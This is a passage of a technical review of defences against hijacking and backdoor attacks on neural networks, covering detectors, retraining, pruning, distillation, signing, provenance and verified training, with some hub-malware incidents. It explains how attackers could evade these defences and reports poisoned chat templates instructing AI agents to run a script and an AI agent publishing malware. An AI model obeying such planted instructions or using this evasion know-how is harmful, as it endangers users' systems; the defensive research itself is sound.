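$$\bar{H}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} H\big(f(x \oplus r_k)\big)$$

Blending a photograph of a cat with images of a truck, a frog and a ship in turn should change the model's predictions and make them less certain. If the photograph contains a backdoor trigger, the model keeps predicting the attacker's chosen class whatever the owner blends in. Low average entropy in the predictions is therefore a sign of a trigger.

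Shi and colleagues tested STRIP against their Osmosis Distillation attack, with CIFAR-10 as the original task and MNIST as the hijacking task. The entropy of the poisoned samples closely matched that of benign ones. They explain that blending destroys the faint traces of the hidden digit, so the model is as uncertain about the result as it is about any other blended image.

STRIP had little chance of succeeding here because it detects a single feature that overrides everything else in the image. A hijacking task has no such feature, since the answer depends on which digit is in the picture. Backdoor detectors that reconstruct the trigger should have the same problem. The test is also limited because Shi and colleagues seem to have run STRIP on the poisoned training images, whereas an owner using it as a filter would run it on the attacker's queries. Their explanation of the result refers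 to samples from the distilled dataset.

### Checking several queries together

HijackFL has a weakness that single-query filters don't use. To read one digit, the attacker sends nine cloaked copies of it, and eight of them should end up near the class that stands for "no". The owner can look for this pattern:

1. For each class, the owner computes a set of target features, called an anchor, just as the attacker does.
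2. When a group of images arrives, the owner extracts the features of each one.
3. The owner measures the distance from every image to every anchor.
4. If exactly one image in the group lies far from an anchor and the rest lie close to it, the owner treats the whole group as an attack.

This defence reduced the ASR to between 10% and 12% on all four pairs of tasks, for both ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2. These are the best results of any defence tested on a hijacking attack, but they depend on the nine copies arriving together and the owner knowing which images form a group. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could send the copies at different times, and that a real service would receive them mixed with many ordinary images.

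The paper also says that the defence has no effect on utility, so it reports no figures for this. That is true for customers who send one image at a time. But a customer who uploads eight photographs of cats and one of a ship might produce the same pattern as an attacker, with eight images near the "cat" anchor and one far away. How often this would happen depends on how close ordinary photographs come to the anchors, which the tests don't show.

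An owner could group the queries more reliably by their content. Each HijackFL query is half image and half cloak, so all nine copies contain the same digit in the same position. The owner could search recent queries for images that overlap this much, even if they arrived hours apart or from different accounts. A busy service would need a lot of storage and computation to keep and compare that many images.

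### Watching how a model changes

The defences so far examine queries, but an owner can also examine the model after each update. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents a method, MIST, for an owner who fine-tunes a trusted model on new data that may be poisoned. MIST compares the change in the model with the changes that clean data normally cause.

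The owner first measures how much a clean update normally changes a model. Fifteen times, they split the trusted training data in half at random, train a model on one half, and fine-tune it on the other. Before and after fine-tuning, they make a histogram for each class of the last convolutional layer's values on clean test images. Pasini and colleagues call this histogram a spectrum. The distance between the two histograms shows how much the update changed the layer's values for that class. This gives 15 examples of a clean update, each with one distance per class.

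After a real update, the owner measures the same distances, $x$, and compares them with the average $\mu$ of the clean examples:

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ describes how much the distances normally vary and how they vary together, so a change counts for more in a class whose distance normally varies little. The owner rejects the update if $D^2$ exceeds the value that 99.9% of clean updates should stay below, which is about 29.6 for a ten-class model. The owner needs only clean images and doesn't have to know what the trigger looks like.

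Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on ResNet-18 with eight backdoor attacks. The table gives the share of models MIST classified correctly as clean or backdoored. FeatuRE, the best of the three other detectors, tries to reconstruct the trigger.

| Dataset | FeatuRE | MIST after one update | MIST after an extra clean update |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 98% | 93% |
| SVHN | 79% | 95% | 88% |
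| GTSRB | 68% | 100% | 90% |
| CelebA | 69% | 86% | 85% |
| Average | 75% | 95% | 89% |

After one update, MIST caught 286 of 320 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. Each dataset seems to have had only ten clean models, which the researchers reused for all eight attacks, so the false-alarm rate is based on just 40 clean models. With an extra clean update in between, MIST flagged six of the 40. The table of these results has its columns in the wrong order, so it appears to show false alarms for most clean models, but the printed accuracies fit only the lower number. An owner who updates a model every week would need to remeasure normal changes periodically.

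Pasini and colleagues did not test MIST on a hijacked model. It might work against Chameleon, because learning a second task from thousands of images should change a network's inner layers at least as much as learning one trigger. But MIST measures only the model's responses to clean images, and a network might learn the second task without changing those responses much. MIST did worst on the eight-class face task that Salem and colleagues also used, where it missed 23 of 80 backdoored models.

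MIST also can't help most of the victims in the hijacking papers, because companies that outsource training and people who download models from a hub have no trusted earlier version to compare with. It suits an owner who trained the first version on trusted data and now adds data from other suppliers. That owner has to train 15 extra models, each on half the data, before checking anything.

### Returning labels without scores

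An owner could also limit the information in each answer by returning only the top-scoring class, without the scores. None of the papers on attacks that use these scores reports testing this defense, so its effects have to be inferred from how each attack works.

Returning only the predicted label, without scores, should weaken CAMH most when the hijacking task has many classes. On CIFAR-100, an attacker who queried a ten-class model once per image could classify at most 10% of images correctly from the labels, compared with about 40% from the scores. Withholding the scores should also severely weaken SnatchML, because a label such as "happy" could match stored photographs of dozens of different people.

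HijackFL would probably lose much less, because it already works like a series of yes-or-no questions. If only one of the nine copies returns its paired class, the labels are enough. The attacker would need the scores only when several copies return their paired classes or none do.

The measure would not weaken Chameleon, Osmosis Distillation or a version of CAMH with an ordinary label mapping, because they use only the winning label. It also doesn't apply to translators or image generators, which output a whole text or picture.

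Returning only the label would make the model less useful to honest customers. A clinic that uses a pneumonia classifier needs to know whether the model's confidence is 51% or 99%, so that a doctor can look at the doubtful cases. As a compromise, the owner could return the label with a rough level of confidence, such as low, medium or high. But a ten-class model would then have 30 possible replies instead of 10, and the most an attacker could get right on 43 equally common traffic signs with one query would rise from 10/43, or 23%, to 30/43, or 70%. That limit is higher than the 59% that He and colleagues' attack on an MNIST model got right with full scores.

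The owner could instead give scores only to customers they know. This would stop an anonymous attacker, but not a dishonest trainer who is also a paying customer with a plausible reason to want the scores.

### Looking for CAMH's noise pattern

A CAMH attacker adds the same noise pattern to every hijacking image. Salem et al. point out that this kind of repetition is a weakness of adversarial reprogramming, because an owner who knows the pattern can easily patch the model against it. They argue that Chameleon avoids this weakness because its camouflaged samples share no pattern. He et al. don't test whether an owner could find the CAMH pattern, but a rough calculation suggests it would be possible.

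The owner could subtract a blurred copy from each query, which leaves only the fine detail. They would then multiply the remaining values of two queries position by position and sum the products. For unrelated images, the positive and negative products mostly cancel. If both images contain the same pattern, its values are multiplied by themselves, which adds a positive amount to the sum.

Suppose each image has $d$ values, the fine detail in an ordinary image has a typical size of $s$, and the pattern has a typical size of $a$. The shared pattern adds about $da^2$ to the total. For unrelated images, the total typically varies by about $s^2\sqrt{d}$ if the values are independent. The ratio between the two is

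$$\frac{da^2}{s^2\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{d}\left(\frac{a}{s}\right)^2$$

A 32 × 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, with detail of size 20 and a pattern of size 10, the ratio is $55.4 \times 0.25$, or about 14, and the owner could spot the pattern from a single pair of queries. With a pattern of size 5, the ratio would be 3.5, and the owner would have to compare more queries to rule out coincidence. Real images would give lower ratios, because neighbouring pixels are not independent and blurring removes part of the pattern.

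Some honest customers would trigger the alarm too. An app that adds the same logo or border to every photograph produces a shared pattern, so the owner would have to look at the images before blocking anyone.

More seriously, the attacker can omit the noise. When He and colleagues left it out and kept the extra layer, the exploitability ratio fell by less than three points. An attacker who expected the owner to search for a pattern could accept that loss, or train the model with dozens of patterns and use each one rarely.

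Removing the noise would still leave images that plainly don't belong to the original task, and the owner could find one by looking at relatively few queries. If 1% of queries come from the attacker, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance ($1 - 0.99^{300}$) of including at least one of them. At 0.1%, the owner would need to look at about 3,000 for the same chance. To avoid this check, the attacker would have to disguise the images, as Chameleon does.

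## Retraining, pruning and copying the model before use

An owner who can't tell whether a model is hijacked can still change it to try to destroy any second task it contains. How practical this is depends on how much data, hardware and staff the defence needs. A company that outsources training usually has trusted labelled data, because it gave that data to the trainer, but it lacks the hardware or the staff. Someone who downloads a model may have only a few labelled examples, and an owner who buys a dataset may have none they can trust. If a defence needs the full dataset and a full training run, the owner might as well train a model from scratch.

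### Training further on trusted data

The cheapest change is to fine-tune the delivered model on trusted examples of the original task. This takes far less computing than full training, so outsourcing would still make sense, but it may not achieve much. Let $\mathcal{L}_o$ and $\mathcal{L}_h$ be the losses on the original and hijacking tasks. A training step of size $\eta$ on the original task changes the hijacking loss by roughly

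$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_h \approx -\eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_h(\theta) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_o(\theta)$$

A hijacked model already does the original task well, so the gradient of that task's loss, $\nabla \mathcal{L}_o$, is close to zero, and retraining on the original task hardly changes how the model does the second task. The owner can take larger steps, but these also lower accuracy on the original task until more training restores it.

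In Li and colleagues' federated-learning tests, updates from honest participants erased the poisoned second task. But that attack came late in training, and a third-party trainer can teach the model both tasks from the start. The conference paper by He and colleagues does not test fine-tuning against CAMH. Fine-tuning would shift the model's logits, so the attacker's private layer might no longer fit them. But the attacker could query the deployed model with labelled traffic-sign images and refit the layer's 473 numbers.

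An owner who trains on someone else's distilled dataset can mix in real images. Shi and colleagues tested this against Osmosis Distillation, with real data making up between 1% and 90% of the mix. Up to 50%, the attack success rate (ASR) fell only slightly and utility hardly rose. Above 70%, the ASR fell sharply and utility rose a lot. They conclude that the attack is robust, because people who choose a distilled dataset would normally add only a little real data.

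The defence may need less real data than that suggests. The paper doesn't say exactly what the percentages measure, but they are probably shares of the combined training set. Otherwise, 50% would mean half of the full CIFAR-10 training set, or 25,000 photographs, and adding that many to 500 distilled images should have raised utility considerably. If they are shares of the combined set, 70% means about 1,170 real images alongside the 500 distilled ones, or about 2% of CIFAR-10. Many owners could label that many images themselves, and they would also get a more accurate model.

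### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the trained model. In the usual method, DP-SGD, the owner shrinks each example's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $c$ and adds random noise to the total for a batch of $B$ examples:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / c)} + \text{noise}\right)$$

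The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ measures how strong the guarantee is, and a smaller budget requires more noise.

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on their poisoned dataset with budgets from 0.5 to 16. The strictest budgets reduced both the attack success rate and utility to about the level of guessing or below. Both began to recover at a budget of 4 and were close to their undefended levels at 8. No budget both stopped the attack and left the model usable, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the noise disrupting both tasks alike.

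The privacy guarantee was unlikely to help here. If training has a privacy budget of $\varepsilon$ for one example, its budget for $k$ examples together is about $k\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, ten poisoned examples could make a given outcome about $e^5$, or 148, times more likely. This attacker supplies all 500 examples. The test also puts DP-SGD at a disadvantage, because noise does more damage when there are few examples to average over. Private training might do better against an attacker who supplies a small share of a large dataset, but Shi and colleagues didn't test that.

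The owner needs no trusted data for this defence, only some extra computing. However, they have to run the training themselves, because a dishonest outside trainer could leave out the noise.

### Removing spare capacity

If a second task relies on capacity that the original task doesn't need, a smaller network should have less room for it. *SnatchML* tests this on clean models. The researchers considered 14 versions of each network, from 10% to 75% of the normal width, and chose one by balancing its loss on the original task against its number of parameters:

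$$\min_m \; \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_o(f_m) + \beta\, \text{Count}(f_m)$$

Here $f_m$ is the network at width $m$. A network at a tenth of its normal width has about 1% of the parameters, because each layer has about a tenth as many inputs and a tenth as many outputs.

The table gives accuracy before and after compression. The attacker matches either logits or, with the model in hand, inner features.

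| Hijacking task | Network | Width kept | Original task | Hijack from logits | Hijack from features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the emotion dataset | Small convolutional | 50% | 96.7% → 94.1% | 29.8% → 24.4% | 32.9% → 32.0% |
| | ResNet-9 | 10% | 93.7% → 93.5% | 25.7% → 21.7% | 29.3% → 29.4% |
| | MobileNet | 45% | 93.9% → 91.5% | 14.8% → 14.3% | 17.6% → 16.3% |
| People in the Olivetti photographs | Small convolutional | 50% | 96.7% → 94.1% | 31.9% → 28.9% | 56.4% → 52.3% |
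| | ResNet-9 | 10% | 93.7% → 93.5% | 23.2% → 14.4% | 47.9% → 35.9% |
| | MobileNet | 45% | 93.9% → 91.5% | 7.4% → 7.0% | 7.6% → 6.6% |
| Viral or bacterial pneumonia | Small convolutional | 10% | 77.6% → 76.4% | 54.4% → 56.4% | 78.7% → 75.9% |
| | ResNet-9 | 10% | 85.3% → 85.1% | 76.4% → 54.1% | 78.7% → 75.6% |
| | MobileNet | 10% | 80.1% → 78.0% | 54.4% → 48.2% | 75.1% → 63.3% |

Compression worked most clearly for ResNet-9 on X-rays. The accuracy of matching logits fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing, while the original task lost only 0.2 points. But matching features still identified the type of pneumonia about three times in four, so compression would not prevent owners from misusing their own models. Most of the other changes are small. The text of *SnatchML* gives the falls for ResNet-9 as 29% on the Olivetti photographs and 38% on pneumonia, but the table shows these figures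 swapped. Both are relative falls rather than percentage points.

This kind of compression also defeats the purpose of outsourcing, because the owner has to train a network at each width. Pruning a delivered model takes little computing, plus some trusted examples to restore lost accuracy, and Mallya and Lazebnik found that networks can lose half their weights with little harm. But pruning usually removes the smallest weights, and the weights that serve a planted second task need not be small. An attacker who trains one network on both tasks also makes the tasks more likely to share features, and removing shared features would damage both.

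*PRJack* (Han, Li and Guo, 2024) reports a hijacking attack whose second task still works after pruning. In tests on several datasets with several pruning methods, it did much better on pruned models than earlier hijacking attacks. Pruning might therefore stop an attacker who doesn't expect it, but a buyer can't rely on that. *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, a paper on language models, shows that an attacker can even build a model that seems harmless until its user prunes it, so an owner who prunes should repeat any safety tests afterwards.

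### Unlearning a named task

*SnatchML* proposes a second defence, meta-unlearning, for owners who can guess what an attacker would want. While training the model on the original task, the owner deliberately makes it worse at the unwanted one. In outline, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_o(\theta) - \beta\, \mathcal{L}_h(\theta)$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$ in the tests. A larger $\beta$ ruined the original task. The algorithm splits this into two steps:

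$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_o(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \nabla \mathcal{L}_h(\theta')$$

As written, the second step starts from the old weights $\theta$ and discards what the first step learned. The models learned their original tasks, so the researchers presumably kept the changes from both steps.

*SnatchML* tests the defence against two attacks: its own matching of logits, and one in which the attacker has enough labelled data to train a separate network for the hijacking task. The table gives accuracy without and with unlearning.

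| Original task | Hijacking task | Network | Original task accuracy | Attack with a trained network | Attack by matching logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Identity | Small convolutional | 94% → 67% | 84% → 12% | 29% → 33% |
| | | ResNet-9 | 95% → 62% | 41% → 11% | 21% → 27% |
| | | MobileNet | 93% → 77% | 65% → 50% | 24% → 23% |
| Gender | Ethnicity | Small convolutional | 87% → 65% | 51% → 15% | 29% → 27% |
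| | | ResNet-9 | 88% → 76% | 44% → 16% | 28% → 32% |
| | | MobileNet | 85% → 67% | 46% → 45% | 29% → 30% |
| Pneumonia | Type of pneumonia | Small convolutional | 80% → 63% | 70% → 38% | 54% → 62% |
| | | ResNet-9 | 83% → 84% | 65% → 65% | 60% → 63% |
| | | MobileNet | 79% → 75% | 67% → 59% | 66% → 60% |

Accuracy on the original task fell by between 4 and 33 points in eight of the nine tests. The paper's attack, matching logits, became more accurate in six of them. One gender classifier was right only 65% of the time, which makes it close to useless, but it still revealed as much about ethnicity as before.

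The large falls in accuracy for the middle attack may also overstate the protection. For the two types of pneumonia, accuracy fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. If both types were equally common in the test, an attacker could reverse every answer and be right 62% of the time. A new network trained on the defended model's outputs would normally correct this reversal, so the researchers may have tested the network they used during unlearning. A new one might be more accurate.

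The main limit is that the owner has to name the task in advance and collect labelled examples of it. The operator of an emotion classifier could reasonably guess that someone will try to use the model to identify people, but would need a collection of named faces to prevent it. The operator of a digit reader probably wouldn't think to make the model unlearn traffic signs. The owner also has to control the training, so the method doesn't suit companies that outsource it. *Non-transferable Pruning* proposes a method with a similar aim, which prunes a model so that others can't adapt it to unauthorised tasks.

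### Copying the model into a fresh one

In distillation, the owner trains a new model, the student, to imitate the delivered one, the teacher. If the owner copies only the winning labels, the student $g$ learns from the teacher $f$ by solving

$$\min_g \sum_x \ell\Big(g(x),\; \arg\max_i f_i(x)\Big)$$

where the sum covers the owner's own images. A student that learns from ordinary photographs never sees a handwritten digit or a traffic sign, so it can pick up the second task only from the teacher's answers about photographs. If the teacher labels 98% of them correctly, the student gets the true label 98% of the time, and only the remaining 2% could carry anything unusual. It should end up about as good at the second task as a clean model, though an attacker can still do whatever a clean model allows.

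None of the hijacking papers tests this, but research on backdoors provides related evidence. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) considers an attacker who controls the teacher but not the student's data or training. It explains that distillation erases artificial triggers because they don't appear in the clean data. A backdoor can survive if its trigger is a pattern that already occurs in that data.

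This suggests copying should work well against Chameleon and CAMH, whose inputs carry camouflage or a noise pattern that ordinary images lack. It should work poorly against Ditto, the attack on translators, because the student would learn the attacker's choice of small words from any film reviews among the owner's texts. Copying a hijacked face generator would have the same problem, because the hidden pictures are part of its normal output.

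Copying the teacher's full scores is riskier than copying labels. *BackWeak* (2025) shows that a backdoor can reach the student through slight shifts in the teacher's scores for harmless images. It also describes neural attention distillation, a way to clean the teacher before copying it. The owner fine-tunes a copy of the teacher on a small clean dataset, then uses the copy as a reference to correct the original's inner layers. According to *BackWeak*, this removes the shifts before they can reach a student.

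The owner's images also have to be trustworthy. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, put a backdoor in a student model by poisoning the images used to copy the teacher, even though the teacher was clean.

Distillation takes a full training run for the student model, so it saves little for a company that already has labelled data and could train on that instead. It makes more sense for someone with good hardware and plenty of unlabelled images, because the downloaded model can label them.

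### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2022 undetectability theorems show that certain backdoors can't be found, but it may still be possible to remove them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their defence needs only query access to the suspect model, which it uses either to build a new model or to answer one query at a time. They call it secure if the result is essentially the same whichever accurate model the owner started from, so that an attacker's choices make no difference. This should cover hijacked models too, because the definition requires only that the suspect model have a low average error on the original task, and it can do anything on particular inputs.

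The simplest example is a linear function. Suppose the correct answer is $3x + 2$ and the attacker has tampered with the model's answer at $x = 10$. Instead of querying the model at 10, the owner queries it at 4 and 6, gets 14 and 20, and extends the line through those points to get 32. The owner repeats this with other random points and takes the median, so a few bad answers do no harm. An attacker can't tamper with most points without making the model visibly inaccurate. Averaging the answers for slightly noisy copies of the input would be less safe, because an attacker can corrupt all the answers near a chosen input.

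Extending the line also magnifies small errors. If the answer at 6 is 20.1, the estimate at 10 becomes 32.3, so an error of 0.1 grows to 0.3. With $n$ input values, the basic method guarantees an answer accurate to within $\delta$ only if the model is accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. For 100 inputs and a final error of 1, the model must be accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs.

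Goldwasser and colleagues proved results for three classes of original task:

| Correct answers are close to | What the owner gets | Trusted labelled examples | Queries to the suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function | One clean answer at a time | None for the basic method | A number that doesn't grow with $n$ |
| A polynomial of degree $d$ | One clean answer at a time | None | In proportion to $d$, whatever $n$ is |
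| A Fourier-heavy function | A whole clean model | Some | A number that grows polynomially with $n$ |

For polynomials, errors can grow by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$, leaving out constants. With 100 inputs and degree 2, that is 160,000.

The third class covers yes-or-no inputs, written as $\pm 1$. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of some of them:

$$f(x) = \sum_S \hat{f}(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

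A function is $\tau$-heavy if every weight $\hat f(S)$ is either zero or at least $\tau$ in size. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs are $\tau$-heavy. The owner queries the suspect model to find which products have large weights, then estimates those weights from trusted examples.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.3. If the model's mean squared error is at most $(\tau/6)^2 = 0.0025$, no weight can differ from its true value by more than 0.1. Weights that should be zero are then at most 0.1, and the rest are at least 0.2, so the attacker can't add a product to the list or hide one. The final weights come from trusted data, so the attacker has no control over the final model.

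The owner can check the model's accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples, but has to assume that the original task belongs to one of these classes. The theorems also assume that inputs are spread evenly over all possible values, which photographs are not. The required accuracy is also very high. For yes-or-no answers with $\tau = 0.3$, the suspect model can be wrong on at most 0.06% of inputs, whereas the best hijacked traffic-sign model in He and colleagues' tests is wrong on about 9%.

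No such method can work for every task and still use fewer resources than training. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the correct answers follow no pattern, querying the suspect model gives the owner no more information than collecting the same number of labelled examples. They hope to find classes of tasks that fit real data better, or to benefit from reading the model's weights, but the theorems don't yet cover an ordinary image classifier.

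For language-model adapters, *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) also doesn't rely on detecting an attack, but it needs the publisher's help. The publisher builds the adapter so that it can't use any information hidden from a chosen safety monitor, and supplies a proof that the buyer can check.

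## Proving where a model came from and how it was trained

An owner who cannot find or remove a second task can ask for evidence of who released the model, whether anyone has changed it since, and what data and code produced its weights.

### Signing a model

A signature lets a user check who released a model and whether its files have changed since. It takes four steps:

1. The publisher puts every file through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code. Changing a single weight gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
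2. The publisher lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key.
4. The user hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

Publishers who don't want to manage private keys can use Sigstore. They log in with an existing account, receive a short-lived certificate and use it to sign the file. A public log records the signature. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log shows who signed a file but not which site distributed it.

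*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for these signatures. NVIDIA has used the format since March 2025 for every model it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF, the industry foundation behind the format, has integrated it into Google's Kaggle hub and built a prototype that signs models automatically during upload.

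Kliukovkin (2026) notes in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that operators still have to set up signature checks by hand when they load a model onto a server. Speed is no reason to skip these checks, because hashing a model while it downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time in his tests, although a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%.

A signature stops an attacker who alters someone else's model or imitates its publisher. Such attackers target hubs. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* that Hugging Face confirmed a cyberattack powered by an AI agent in July 2026. An intruder who replaced a model's files on a hub wouldn't have the publisher's private key, so the signature check would fail.

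Signing a model doesn't stop a dishonest publisher. A trainer who hijacks a model with CAMH can sign it, and the signature will be valid because the trainer did release that file. The signature still has some use after the fact, since it ties the trainer to the hijacked model.

### When users run a different file from the signed one

Many people run a compressed copy of a language model, usually made by someone other than the model's developer. The developer's signature doesn't cover that copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that the person who compressed the model could sign the copy, but a dishonest person could also put a valid signature on a backdoored one. To show that the copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the compression and get the same file.

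Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, and found model files in 198. None of these recorded the software environment used to produce the files, partly because GGUF has no field for it, so outsiders lacked some of the information needed to repeat the work. After supplying two missing settings for four repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors.

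One of those settings controls rounding. Some programs round after a multiplication and again after the next addition, while others round only once, after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.01 the first way and 0.0088 the second. Such differences can change the stored weights even when everyone is honest, and they are a bigger problem when someone tries to repeat a whole training run.

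### Records of what went into a model

A provenance record describes how a file was made. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that in SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, the record names the builder, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of all the inputs. For a model, these would be the training service, the training script and the hashes of the datasets. A trainer who writes their own record can leave out the hijacking dataset, so the record is more trustworthy if an independent service writes it automatically during training.

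An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components, such as its datasets, licences and base model. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman generated these lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each (*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, 2026). The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. Only 39% named a dataset, 0.2% had a meaningful description, and the field for training information was empty in all of them.

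That last figure may reflect the software that generated the lists more than the publishers. The intended-use field was also empty in all 97,940 lists, although describing intended use is one of the main purposes of a model card, the page that accompanies a model on a hub.

Even a complete list contains only what the publisher declares. It would help most after someone discovers a poisoned dataset, because owners could then find out which models were trained on it.

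### Safe file formats and scanners

Model files saved with pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, can contain code that runs as soon as a user loads the file. The safetensors format stores only weights, and NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes it as guaranteeing no remote code execution.

Code can still arrive by other routes. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, examined around 45,000 repositories with custom model-loading code across five hubs. Users often have to allow this code to run before they can use the model. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found six previously unknown flaws in loading methods advertised as secure, each of which let an attacker run code. They conclude that a file format can't guarantee safe loading.

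None of this affects a second task that a model has learned, because a hijacked model saved as Safetensors is a list of numbers, just like a clean one.

Scanners have the same limitation, even those that run the model. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a scanner that loads a model, gives it a made-up input, and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. ModelShield scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. A hijacked classifier would pass because it does both tasks with the same multiplications and makes no unusual requests to the operating system.

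Four existing scanners detected between 29% and 93% of the 41 malicious models. The comparison favours ModelShield, because the 41 are the ones it found. Ali and Case also ran the other scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked their 565 alerts by hand. Only eight of the flagged models were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them.

The totals that scanning companies publish are a poor measure of the number of attacks because so many of the alarms are false. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, a security firm, examined over four million Hugging Face models and identified about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them.

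### What attackers have put on hubs

The recorded incidents involved malicious code or instructions. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes the discovery of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024. The attackers used Pickle to run code, and other attackers were still doing so a year later.

Several attacks in 2026 used fake copies of well-known models:

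- In March, someone uploaded a supposed Qwen2 language model whose weights file was 10 kilobytes instead of about 300 megabytes. It gave the attacker remote control of the user's computer, and had 108 downloads in the three days before Ali and Case detected it.
- In May, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter* (2026) exposed an imitation of an OpenAI release with over 200,000 downloads. A script in the repository fetched software that steals passwords and other data.
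- In October, Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported on fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency on their users' computers. One of the most popular contained no neural network.
- In November, ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) described a fake Llama model that stole login details. An AI agent had built and published it.

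Another attack in November came closer to changing a model's behaviour. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), five language models with 2,428 downloads carried altered chat templates, the short scripts that prepare each prompt. Some templates made the model begin its answers with a malicious command, and others contained instructions for AI agents to download and run a script. The attack did not involve the weights, and a free tool can rebuild a clean file with identical weights.

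None of these attackers trained a model to do a second task. The cryptocurrency miners stole computing power, but they used malicious code, which is far easier than parasitic computing through a classifier. The lack of a recorded hijack is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because scanners look for malicious code and a hijacked model doesn't have to contain any.

### Training logs that a client can rerun

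Verified training aims to show that particular data and code produced the delivered weights. Training can be written as a function,

$$\theta = T(D, c, r)$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $c$ is the code, and $r$ covers the starting weights and every random choice, such as the order of the examples. If the client fixes all three, there is only one correct set of weights $\theta$, apart from differences in rounding.

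The simplest evidence is a log of the training run. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues have the trainer save the weights at regular intervals and record which examples were used between saves. The client can then rerun a few intervals from their starting weights and compare each result with the next saved weights.

He and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 models for 150 passes through the data. Saving the weights after each pass would take about 7 gigabytes, and rerunning five passes would take about 3% of the original computing. A CAMH trainer uses the hijacking dataset in every pass, so rerunning any one of them on the client's data alone should give clearly different weights. If the trainer used it in only $k$ of $n$ passes, then $q$ random checks would find at least one of these with a probability of about

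$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)^q$$

For 15 of the 150 passes, 20 checks would give an 88% chance.

The client has to accept small differences, because different graphics chips round differently and the errors build up over thousands of steps. A dishonest trainer can exploit this tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2023) describes ways to forge logs with little computation. The forger in that paper wants credit for training someone else's model, so it is unclear how easily a trainer could use forged logs to hide a second task.

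Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed the tolerance in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). In their method, the trainer computes at higher precision than necessary and records how to round the borderline cases. They reproduced training runs exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, for models of up to 117 million parameters. But an auditor who repeats the whole run must pay for the training again, so the method makes more sense for settling a dispute than for checking every delivery.

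### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A cryptographic proof of training lets the client check the training without rerunning it, and the trainer can keep the data and weights secret. However, the trainer has to do a great deal of extra computing. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image network with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per step. The client could check the proof in a fraction of a second.

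At that speed, proving one pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs would take 3,125 steps, or about a month. Proving 150 passes would take 13 years. Later systems may be faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to make such proofs routine, even for a small classifier.

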